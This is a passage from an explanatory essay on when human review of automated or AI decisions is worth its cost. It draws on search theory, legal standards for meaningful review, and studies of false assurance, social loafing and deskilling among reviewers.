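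A reviewer who reads the machine's output before judging the case is in the same position. Amin and colleagues prove, for a common class of loss functions, that the realised benefit of showing a person an AI system's output is the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. Their model then predicts how this benefit depends on overlap, the share of the system's evidence that the person already has, if the person neglects the correlation:

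- When overlap is low, seeing the output helps.
- When overlap is intermediate, the output of a weak system makes the person's decisions worse, while that of a strong one improves them.
- When overlap is high, the person should decide alone until the system is good enough to decide alone.

In the model, a more capable system doesn't reduce the overlap between its evidence and the reviewer's if it draws on the same pool. It collects more of both what the reviewer knows and what the reviewer doesn't, in roughly fixed proportions. This theoretical result assumes that evidence is drawn at random, but it suggests that organisations should look for reviewers with different evidence before they look for cleverer ones. For example, a phone call to the applicant may reveal an error that rereading the file can't.

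### Measuring what one party knows beyond the other

Accuracy measured separately can't show whether two judges have the same blind spots. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose a measure that can:

complementary value = best expected payoff from the decisions and a new signal − best expected payoff from the decisions alone

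To test whether a reviewer adds anything, an analyst needs past cases with known outcomes. The analyst fits two statistical models to predict the right answer, one from the machine's decisions alone and the other from those decisions plus the reviewer's verdicts, then compares the payoffs from acting on each model's predictions. If the second payoff is no higher, the reviewer has added nothing that anyone could use.

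Guo, Wu and colleagues tested the measure on 421 Americans who estimated house prices in Ames, Iowa. Participants saw six features of each house, but two were hard to use because the researchers had relabeled them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values. One AI model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that both models had an average error of about 14%. Judged by accuracy, it made no difference which model people had.

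The six-feature model had the higher complementary value. Used in the best way, it could take 4.6 percentage points off the error that remained after the best use of people's own guesses, against 2.0 for the four-feature model. But when people revised their guesses after seeing a model's estimate, their average error fell by 6.2 points with the six-feature model and 6.0 with the four-feature model. These reductions are larger because they start from the raw guesses. The six-feature model helped more, as predicted, but people used little of its extra information. When the researchers also highlighted the features that contributed information people lacked, the gap widened, with reductions of 6.9 points for the six-feature model and 5.3 for the four-feature model.

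The researchers had built the gap in knowledge into this experiment, but they also applied the measure to existing data on chest X-rays. In that data, each of five AI models added information to radiologists' reports, and the reports added information to each model.

The results for deepfake videos were much less encouraging. An AI model's predictions contained about 65% of the usable information about whether a video was fake, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the model's predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%. If these people had been reviewers with the final say, their decisions would have lost more than half of the usable information in the model's predictions.

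### Can a review be useful if it changes no decision?

One objection to this way of valuing reviews is that it includes only the benefit of better decisions. A review may also give people somebody to complain to, leave a record for a court, or deter carelessness and fraud. An organisation might want all three even if the reviewer never overturns a decision.

Reviews can have value even if they haven't changed a decision, because the value of information is an average over what might happen. If a machine makes an error once in 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, 500 reviews have a 74% chance of catching no errors. If each error costs $100,000, those reviews still save $30,000 on average, before counting false alarms and wages.

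The case for a review is much weaker when the reviewer can't change the decision. An applicant who brings new evidence to such a reviewer will be heard but will get the same answer. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that a right to human review needs more than an invitation to appeal. People must be able to find out the grounds for a decision and raise an objection that matters. An objection can matter only if someone who hears it can act on it.

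Deterrence depends on the catch rate, which is the chance of getting caught. A sham review may deter a dishonest claims handler until the handler notices that no claims are ever sent back.

Records are the best case for the objection. A note of what was in the file and why the decision was made can help a later judge, even if the reviewer who wrote it would never have disagreed with the decision. But the benefit comes from the judge's ability to disagree, and software can log the file's contents more cheaply than a reviewer can. A reviewer's note adds something if it gives the reviewer's own reasons, but a reviewer who never considers the alternative has no reasons of their own to give.

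### Legal tests of meaningful review

Lawmakers have also had to distinguish real review from mere sign-off. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with some exceptions. A company can't avoid this rule by having an employee approve the decisions without examining them. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

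California's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, have a three-part test of human involvement. According to the summary in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

Colorado's law, which takes effect on the same day, gives people a right to "meaningful human review" after an unfavourable decision, as far as is commercially reasonable. This review is an appeal rather than a check before the decision takes effect, but the same reasoning applies. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, the reviewer must consider the primary evidence, must not default to the system's output and must have the authority to override the decision.

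The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) came close to Good's condition for a positive value by defining a meaningful review as one that "could change the Adverse Outcome". To decide whether a review was commercially reasonable, a company had to weigh, among other things, the harm from the decision, the value of looking at the available evidence and the cost of the review. For severe and irreversible denials of a basic need such as housing, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable, but the company could rebut this by showing that a review could not change the outcome.

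In one of the draft's examples, a property company's software recommends against renewing a lease because of the tenant's record of violations, but the software has no record that investigators cleared the tenant of some of them. Under the draft, checking and rerunning the software would not be a meaningful review, since it would still lack that fact. The reviewer would have to look at the tenant's own evidence. The draft also barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. This removes one source of shared errors, but also any help that a system with different evidence could give.

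The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text on a separate question, whether an AI system's output influenced the original decision enough for the law to apply. If an employer sees a candidate's score before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output had enough influence. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the system's output also counts as evidence. As of early December, the rules were not yet final, and a court had suspended enforcement of the law in a challenge by the AI company xAI.

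These are sensible tests of whether a reviewer can disagree, but they reveal little about whether the disagreement is worth anything. The reviewer who objected at random to 2,000 decisions would have plenty of evidence of overruling the machine, but nine tenths of those reversals would be spoils. The August draft even treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful, although a reversal can also be a spoil. A company could meet all of these legal standards without finding out how many of its reviewer's objections were right.

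## How long must a review last to be worth its cost?

The reviewer who objected at random to 2,000 decisions could have done so without opening a file. A reviewer who spends no time on a case can only object at random, so they should approve every decision if the machine is usually right.

With more time, the reviewer starts to tell wrong decisions from right ones. The best length for a review depends on how quickly that happens.

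### The detection curve

The **detection curve** gives the catch rate as a function of the time *V* that the reviewer spends checking. Lijo uses the curve

*s*(*V*) = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time the reviewer would need to find an error that is there. The formula follows if the reviewer has the same chance of finding a still-hidden error in every minute of looking. If κ is 5 minutes, the reviewer catches 18% of errors in one minute, 63% in five and 86% in ten. The first minute catches 18 of every 100 errors and the tenth catches only three.

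With the same κ, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim would catch 0.4% of the errors. Cigna's doctors may have a very different κ, but they would catch most errors at that speed only if κ were about a second.

The curve comes from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman helped develop for the US Navy in the 1940s. *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) deals with how to divide a limited search effort among the places where a target might be. A review is the simplest case, a search of one place for an error that may not be there.

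### When to stop checking

Lijo counts all costs in minutes. An error that the reviewer finds takes *R* minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs somebody *C* minutes later. An organisation that measures harm in money can convert it at the reviewer's hourly cost, so at $60 an hour a $600 error costs 600 minutes. Per decision,

expected minutes = *V* + *p* × *s*(*V*) × *R* + *p* × (1 − *s*(*V*)) × *C*

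After *V* minutes, the probability that the decision contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is *p* × e^(−*V*/κ). The reviewer finds such an error at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and finding it saves *C* − *R* minutes. Another moment of checking is therefore worth its cost as long as

*p* × e^(−*V*/κ) × (*C* − *R*) / κ > 1

This holds until the probability of an undetected error has fallen to κ / (*C* − *R*). Writing *p*† for that threshold and solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

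*p*† = κ / (*C* − *R*)

*V*\* = κ × ln(*p* / *p*†)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the machine's error rate is already below *p*†, the best checking time is zero.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error loses 600 minutes, so *p*† is 5/590, or 0.85%. The last column below is the saving compared with no review, after subtracting checking time.

| Error rate | Best checking time (minutes) | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 10,000 decisions | Net minutes saved per decision |
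|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 85 | 0.07 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 85 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 85 | 15.6 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 85 | 41.7 |

### Why a better machine may not mean fewer escaped errors

The number of escaped errors is the same in the last four rows, although the machine in the bottom row errs ten times as often as the one in the 1% row. Above *p*†, a better machine shortens the review but doesn't change how many errors get through. The reviewer always stops when the probability of an undetected error falls to 0.85%, and gets there sooner if the machine's error rate is closer to that level to begin with.

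Each tenfold fall in the error rate cuts checking time by about 2.3 × κ, or 11.5 minutes here, as long as the rate stays above *p*†. Below *p*†, the reviewer stops checking, and further improvements in the machine do reduce the number of escaped errors.

An organisation could instead keep its reviews the same length when the machine improves. If the error rate fell from 5% to 1% and the reviewer still checked each decision for 8.9 minutes, only 17 errors per 10,000 decisions would go uncaught. But the extra eight minutes of checking would save only four minutes of later trouble per decision.

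Faster checking reduces escaped errors. If the machine cited the page behind each figure and κ fell to 2.5 minutes, *p*† would also halve, and only 42 errors per 10,000 decisions would escape. At an error rate of 5%, the best checking time would fall from 8.9 to 6.2 minutes. At 1%, it would rise from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes, because a longer check would now catch enough errors to justify the time.

All this assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate and stops at the right moment. Lijo also shows that a reviewer who overrates the machine works faster and lets more errors through. Even with accurate information, people may stop too early or too late. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, ten subjects had to search for faults and then judge them, and their behaviour was optimal only in some respects.

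### Other detection curves

The finding that the number of escaped errors is constant depends on the exponential curve. Lijo also tried Weibull curves, on which the chance of finding a remaining error rises or falls as the search goes on. With those curves, the logarithmic formula failed, and the number of escaped errors changed with the machine's error rate.

Whether the reviewer commits to a fixed checking time also matters. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error found, the share of decisions with an escaped error is 0.84% when the machine's error rate is 2%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%, so slightly more errors escape when the machine is better.

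The exponential curve doesn't suit every search. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered it fairly realistic for many military uses but saw "definite drawbacks" in others. The curve describes a searcher who may look at the same spot twice, which a reviewer working down a checklist doesn't do. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) treats random search as the lower bound on an inspector's performance and systematic search as the upper bound.

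Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a file from start to finish and recognises any error on reaching it. The reviewer then catches another 10% of the errors each minute, so the last minute is worth as much as the first. With the same costs as before, the reviewer should read the whole file, and so catch every error, if the error rate is above 10/590, or 1.7%, and otherwise read none of it. An AI reviewer that Lijo tested also caught every planted error once it had looked up all nine lines of the accounts.

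Most reviewers can't catch every error, however long they look. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019), on soldiers looking for targets, multiplies the exponential curve by a ceiling that is often below 100%. If a reviewer could never find more than 90% of errors, 185 errors per 10,000 decisions would escape in Lijo's example at an error rate of 10%, and 105 at 2%. Fewer errors would then escape with a better machine, because it would make fewer of the errors that the reviewer can't find.

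### Measured catch rates

Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988), in *Lung lesions*, tested how much a trained person can see in a chest X-ray in an instant. They showed four observers X-rays of 40 patients with subtle lung cancers, 40 patients with obvious ones and 40 healthy people.

| Viewing time | Subtle cancers caught | Obvious cancers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 30% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 74% | 98% |

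The observers could find most of the obvious cancers in a quarter of a second, but they missed about a quarter of the subtle ones even with unlimited time. Both how quickly reviewers find errors and the maximum share of errors they find therefore depend on the kind of error. An organisation that estimates κ from blatant mistakes will make its reviews too short for subtle ones.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) comes closer to the review of an automated decision. In its first experiment, 47 people used ten facts about a student to predict whether the student would pass a class. They also saw an AI model's prediction, which the researchers had sometimes reversed to make it wrong. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, depending on the block, and couldn't move on early.

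Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. On the other cases, they disagreed with the model about 10% of the time regardless of the time limit. The model was also wrong in some of those cases, so the 10% isn't exactly a false-alarm rate, but it suggests that people with more time didn't simply object more often.

An exponential curve that starts at zero and reaches 48% after 10 seconds would reach 80% after 25. The real gain was smaller, as one would expect if some errors were easy to spot and others very hard. The gain is also uncertain, since the researchers' 95% interval corresponds to about 2 to 27 points.

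A longer review can be worthwhile even with this flatter curve. If the machine errs in 2% of cases, spending 15 more seconds on each of 10,000 decisions would take 42 hours and catch 38 more errors. The extra time is worth spending if an escaped error loses at least 66 minutes more than a repair would take.

Extra review time helps much less when reviewers already take a long time. *Computed tomographic colonography* analysed reports on CT scans of the bowel, in which radiologists look for growths called polyps. Radiologists spent an average of 30.5 minutes on scans they called normal. Those who took about five minutes (16%) longer had a polyp detection rate about 1% higher. The slower radiologists may have differed in other ways, so the extra time may not have caused even this small gain.

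The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 12 experienced airline inspectors examine the same Boeing 737 and some test pieces. The FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) found that the more deliberate inspectors, who took longer, performed better. Most inspectors' results depended more on searching for flaws than on judging what they found, which supports treating a review as a search. Individual differences were large, though. For a 90% chance of detecting a crack, 11 of the inspectors needed it to be between 0.16 and 0.36 inches long, while the twelfth needed it to be 0.91 inches long.

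The same report cites earlier research in which hurried factory inspectors rejected more bad items but also more good ones. So a shorter review can have a higher catch rate than a longer one and still be worse, if the reviewer saves time by objecting on weaker grounds.

### Start-up time

On Lijo's curve, the reviewer starts catching errors in the first second. That may be nearly true of an X-ray, which shows all the evidence at once. But someone reviewing a benefit claim has to open the file, find the relevant documents and learn what the applicant asked for before they can notice an error.

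Lijo's model has no such start-up time, but one is easy to add. Let *t*₀ be the minutes that pass before the reviewer can catch anything, so the whole review lasts *t*₀ + *V*. The search model for soldiers has a similar delay of 0.5 to 1 second, the time an observer needs to move a mouse and click on the target.

Once the reviewer has read the case, the start-up time is gone whatever happens next, so the best checking time is still *V*\*. But the review as a whole pays only if it saves more than *t*₀. With *x* = *p* / *p*†, the condition is

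κ × (*x* − 1 − ln *x*) > *t*₀

The last column of the table for Lijo's example gives the left side. At an error rate of 1%, checking saves 0.07 minutes, or about four seconds, so a review with a longer start-up time is not worth doing. With a start-up time of two minutes, a review is worth doing only if *x* is above 2.18, which means an error rate above 1.85%. At that rate the best checking time is 3.9 minutes, so the shortest review worth doing lasts 5.9 minutes.

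Higher stakes don't shorten this minimum, which depends only on κ and *t*₀. If an escaped error meant a loss of 6,000 minutes instead of 600, a review would be worthwhile at an error rate as low as about 0.18%, but it would still have to last at least 5.9 minutes. An organisation that gives this reviewer three minutes per case is therefore making a mistake whatever the error rate or stakes, unless its reviewer time is already paid for and has no other use. It should either allow more time or skip the review.

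The next table gives the minimum for other start-up times, with κ still at 5 minutes. The last column uses the costs in Lijo's example.

| Start-up time (minutes) | Shortest useful review (minutes) | Its catch rate | Error rate at which review starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 34% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 3.9 | 44% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 5.9 | 54% | 1.85% |
| 5 | 10.7 | 68% | 2.7% |

False alarms raise the threshold in the same way if their rate doesn't depend on how long the review lasts. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, mistaken objections add an average of about 0.3 minutes per review if each leads to a ten-minute second look. If each instead overturned the decision and wasted 600 minutes, the average addition would be about 17 minutes. At an error rate of 5%, the review would then no longer be worthwhile, because checking saves only 15.6 minutes. If the false-alarm rate fell as the reviewer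 read more of the file, the best review would be longer than the formula predicts.

The time needed to decide a case from scratch is the upper limit on how long a review is worth doing. At an error rate of 10%, the best review in the example lasts 14.3 minutes including start-up. If a person could decide the case equally well in 12 minutes without the machine, the organisation would do better to drop the machine than to review it. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) draws the same distinction for document work in financial firms. Where checking takes much less effort than producing the output, as in copying fixed fields from a fund document, a tool is worth using even if people review everything. Where the work depends heavily on judgement, checking can take nearly as much effort as deciding, and then the tool isn't worth using.

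### Dividing reviewer time over a queue

Reviewers often have a fixed number of hours to clear a queue. Suppose 100 similar cases arrive and the organisation has 200 minutes of reviewer time. Dividing the time equally gives each case two minutes. If the start-up time is also two minutes, the reviewer opens all 100 files and uses all 200 minutes without catching an error.

The table shows the share of all errors in the queue that the reviewer catches if the organisation randomly picks fewer cases for review and gives each more time. κ is again 5 minutes.

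| Cases reviewed | Minutes per case | Errors caught, two-minute start-up | Errors caught, no start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 4 | 16% | 28% |
| 34 | 5.9 | 18% | 24% |
| 20 | 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 10 | 20 | 10% | 10% |

Without a start-up time, it is best to spread the minutes across all 100 cases, because a reviewer always catches more errors in the first minute on a new case than in another minute on a case already checked. With a two-minute start-up, it is best to review 34 cases for 5.9 minutes each and leave the other 66 alone. As before, reviews of 5.9 minutes catch the most errors per minute of reviewer time, so if a review of that length isn't worth the time, no other length will be.

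Avoiding the top row matters more than choosing the exact length. Reviews of four or ten minutes catch nearly as many errors as reviews of the best length. If the organisation can tell which cases are most likely to be wrong, it can also catch more errors by reviewing those than by choosing cases at random.

If the machine errs in 5% of cases, the queue contains five errors on average. Without a limit on reviewer time, the best policy would be to spend 10.9 minutes on every case, about 18 hours in all. With 200 minutes of reviewer time, the organisation catches about 0.9 errors, which saves around 540 minutes of repairs and later trouble. That is well above the 200 minutes spent, so this organisation should hire more reviewers.

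Cutting the start-up time may be cheaper. If someone arranged the documents so that a reviewer could begin checking after half a minute, the same 200 minutes would cover 77 cases at 2.6 minutes each and catch 26% of the errors instead of 18%. But if the machine that made the decision also generates a summary for the reviewer, the summary may leave out the same fact that the decision failed to account for.

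Some organisations can't leave 66 cases unreviewed because a law or contract requires them to review every case. They have to find more reviewer time or reduce the start-up time. Spending two minutes on each case would satisfy a rule based on the number of reviews, but would catch no errors.

The second experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* used the same kind of student predictions to test different ways of dividing a fixed amount of time. Several groups had an average of 17.5 seconds per case. One group had 17.5 seconds for every case, and another had 10 or 25 seconds at random. Two more groups had 25 seconds when the AI model's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, and the researchers told one of these groups how confident the model was.

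| Division of time | Overall accuracy | Catch rate when the model was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| By the model's confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| By confidence, with the confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Giving participants more time on doubtful cases made almost no difference unless they also knew that the model was unsure. Without that information, they disagreed more often with the model's confident predictions, most of which were right. The researchers suspect that participants came to distrust the model because they had extra time to examine only its least certain predictions. Even with the information, the gain in overall accuracy was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

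## How can a review give false assurance?

**False assurance** is more confidence in a reviewed decision than the review's catch rate warrants. The reviewer who spent two minutes on each of 100 files used all of that time on start-up and caught no errors, but still passed all 100 decisions. It would be a mistake to trust those decisions more because a person had looked at them.

False assurance does harm when someone acts on it, for example by dropping another safeguard or testing the machine less carefully. More errors may then get through than with no review, even if the reviewer never overturns a correct decision.

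### What a pass proves

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a decision is wrong after the reviewer passes it:

chance of error after a pass = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose a machine errs in 2% of cases, and a reviewer catches 20% of the errors and almost never objects to a correct decision. Of 10,000 decisions, 200 are wrong. The reviewer objects to 40 and passes the other 160, along with the 9,800 correct ones. A decision that passes review therefore has a 1.6% chance of being wrong (160 in 9,960). Someone who assumed that the reviewer caught 95% of errors would put that chance at 0.1%.

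| Catch rate | Wrong decisions passed per 10,000 | Chance of error after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 2.0% |
| 20% | 160 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 100 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 20 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 2 | 0.02% |

When errors and false alarms are both rare, the chance that a decision is wrong after it passes review is close to *p*(1 − *s*), where *p* is the chance of an error before review and *s* is the share of errors the reviewer catches. A decision that passes is ten times less likely to be wrong than before review only if the reviewer catches about 90% of errors.

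The number of objections doesn't show how good the review is. Forty justified objections in 10,000 decisions could mean that the machine errs in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches 20% of the errors, that it errs in 0.4% and the reviewer catches them all, or that it errs in 8% and the reviewer catches one in 20. In the last case, 760 wrong decisions get through. A manager who sees few objections may conclude that the machine is excellent when the reviewer is missing almost all of its errors.

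### Dropping a later check

Suppose a specialist checks every decision and catches 50% of the errors. The organisation then adds a quick review that catches 20%, and lets the specialist go because every decision already gets a review. The share of decisions with an escaped error rises from 0.5*p* to 0.8*p*, where *p* is the error rate. If *p* is 2%, 160 errors escape per 10,000 decisions instead of 100. If the organisation had kept both checks, and they caught errors independently, 80 would have escaped.

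The organisation might instead keep the specialist but allow less time per case. If the specialist then catches less than 37.5% of the errors that get past the quick review, more errors escape than before the organisation added it. At exactly 37.5%, the share of errors that escape is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, the same as before.

Replacing the specialist can still make sense if the specialist's time costs more than 60 extra errors. But the organisation can't make that comparison if it assumes all reviews are equally good. Companies in high-hazard industries sometimes count human checks as safeguards in a safety case, the formal argument that a plant is safe. Watson and Sides write in *Check Mate* that people trust such checks despite a lack of evidence for them.

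### Less care before the review

A system's developers may also take less care because they know that someone will check its output. If this multiplies the error rate by more than 1 / (1 − *s*), more errors escape than if there were no review. With a catch rate *s* of 20%, the limit is 1.25, so the review does net harm if the error rate rises from 2% to above 2.5%. With a catch rate of 90%, the error rate would have to rise more than tenfold.

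Developers who know what share of errors the reviewer catches, and who bear the consequences of the errors, can weigh the savings from taking less care against the extra errors. Developers who overestimate that share will misjudge this trade-off. Suppose they think the reviewer catches 60% of errors and let the error rate rise from 2% to 4%, expecting 1.6% of decisions to be wrong after the review. If the reviewer catches only 20%, 3.2% will be wrong.

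There is little direct evidence on how often reviews give false assurance, and the best experiments studied pairs of human inspectors. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for a rare target letter, a stand-in for reading mammograms. Some worked alone, while others knew that a second inspector would search the same images. These first inspectors took no less care than people working alone. When they knew the second inspector would see their marks, they averaged 8.9 seconds per image, against 7.6 for people working alone, though this difference could be due to chance. However, a developer who never hears which errors the reviewer caught may have less reason to be careful.

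### Reviewers who trust the machine too much

In the search model from the previous section, the best time to stop checking depends on the machine's error rate. Lijo works out what happens if the reviewer underestimates this rate by a factor of *m*.

The reviewer then stops κ × ln *m* minutes too early, and *m* times as many errors escape. The additional escaped errors amount to (*m* − 1) × *p*† per decision. Each costs *C* − *R* minutes more than an error the reviewer catches. Because *p*† is κ / (*C* − *R*), the extra cost is κ × (*m* − 1) minutes per decision. Subtracting the checking time saved gives

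loss from over-trust = κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

The formula holds as long as the reviewer still thinks some checking is worthwhile. The table uses the costs from Lijo's earlier example and assumes the machine errs in 10% of cases.

| Error rate the reviewer believes | Checking time (minutes) | Escaped errors per 10,000 decisions | Minutes lost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 | 85 | 0 |
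| 5% | 8.9 | 169 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 424 | 12.0 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 847 | 33.5 |

An organisation that measured only speed would rate the reviewer in the bottom row the best of the four. Overestimating the machine's error rate does much less harm than underestimating it. A reviewer who thinks the machine errs ten times as often as it does loses only about seven minutes per decision.

In this model, even the reviewer in the bottom row saves about eight minutes per decision compared with no review. Over-trust by the reviewer alone makes a review less useful, but the review does net harm only if someone else relies on it too.

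The formula depends on the exponential detection curve. But Lijo also proves that, for any detection curve, if a reviewer believes the error rate is lower and chooses the best checking time for that belief, they never check longer or let fewer errors through than they would have otherwise.

Lijo then tested the effect on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked briefs that each contained nine figures about three companies, using a tool that showed one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. With those values, checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in each of 12 briefs out of 40 (30%).

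| What the reviewer learned about the error rate | Average lookups | Briefs with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | about 9 | 0 of 40 |
| 3% | about 2 | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| 3%, with an instruction to treat this as unverified | about 2 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

The false figure cut the catch rate from 100% to 25% because the AI reviewer looked up fewer lines. It still corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. The warning didn't solve the problem. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

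Given the prices in its instructions, the reviewer was right to skip a full check if it believed the 3% figure. The fault lay with whoever supplied that figure. Lijo cites research on code review by language models in which removing misleading information restored detection, but warning against it did not. An organisation that hasn't verified its machine's error rate may therefore do better to leave the figure out than to include it with a caveat. The experiment was small and tested only one AI model, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

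### Do people look less hard when someone else also checks?

**Social loafing** is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people do this when their partner is a robot. In the experiment, 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others saw marks that supposedly came from a robot that had inspected the boards first. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session but missed five defects in the last quarter.

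People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects (85%), and people working after the robot found 3.3 (66%). Both groups searched about the same area for about the same time and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot looked at the defects without really taking them in. An organisation that monitored its reviewers' time, or even which parts of the file they opened, would not have noticed the difference.

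The sample was small, and the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Assuming participants left the robot's correct marks in place, the robot and person together found about 98% of all defects, compared with about 80% for people working alone. The review would give false assurance to someone who assumed that the second check was as good as a check by a person working alone.

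In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner and expected only the team's performance to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the two together did better than one person.

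But social loafing isn't inevitable. In Cymek's letter-search experiments, pairs who couldn't see each other's marks found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. That is slightly more than the 65% expected from two people working independently. Second inspectors who saw marks from a seemingly reliable partner spent less time on each image than first inspectors. They also found slightly fewer targets than people working alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Hiding the first answer may therefore help keep the second check independent, especially if the reviewer has other work to do.

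Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before giving it to a patient. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses completed one for 93.5% of these doses, but only 1% got an independent check. In nearly all the other checks, the first nurse shared information that could have influenced the second.

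Required double-checks were not associated with a statistically significant reduction in errors. They were associated with an estimated 11% lower odds of an error, but the data were consistent with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 of the doses that required a double-check went without a complete one, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. When nurses chose to double-check a dose without having to, the odds of an error were 29% lower, perhaps partly because careful nurses double-check more often. Double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average, so the required ones took about 355 hours in total.

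Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, note that studies often count a documented second check as compliance, whether or not the second nurse checked independently. They also cite an earlier review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors more than single-checking. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids to patients, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps.

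Nurses may skip a second check because they think it adds nothing. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observation and interview study in children's wards, quotes a nurse on a dose that hadn't changed for three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The nurse is probably right about most doses, which also makes it hard to notice how little the check catches. Another nurse said managers had refused to stop requiring two nurses to check oral medicines, although it wasn't a legal requirement.

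### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers who always work with a good automated tool may lose the ability to work without it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems wears down the skills people need to oversee them.

Gan and Gan show how this can happen without anyone being complacent. They model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. The organisation knows that skills fade without practice, and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost.

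Human skill adds less when the checker is better. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the weakest checker keeps enough skill to raise its catch rate from 47% to 87% while the checker works. With the strongest checker, the same skill would raise it only from 99.1% to 99.9%, so the organisation with that checker stops routine practice altogether.

| Automated checker | Catch rate while it works | Catch rate when it first fails | Catch rate ten periods later |
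|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker still misses fewer errors over the long run, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. Letting skills fade can therefore be a reasonable choice. But taking the 99.3% as proof that the staff could manage alone would be false assurance. Retraining them after a failure would also come too late for the decisions they had to review in the meantime.

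These figures come from a simulation. For evidence from practice, Gan and Gan cite a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced AI to help find growths. The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

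The study doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. It compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI, so differences between the patients or other changes over time could explain some or all of the drop. The doctors may also have kept their skill but put in less effort when they had no AI.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

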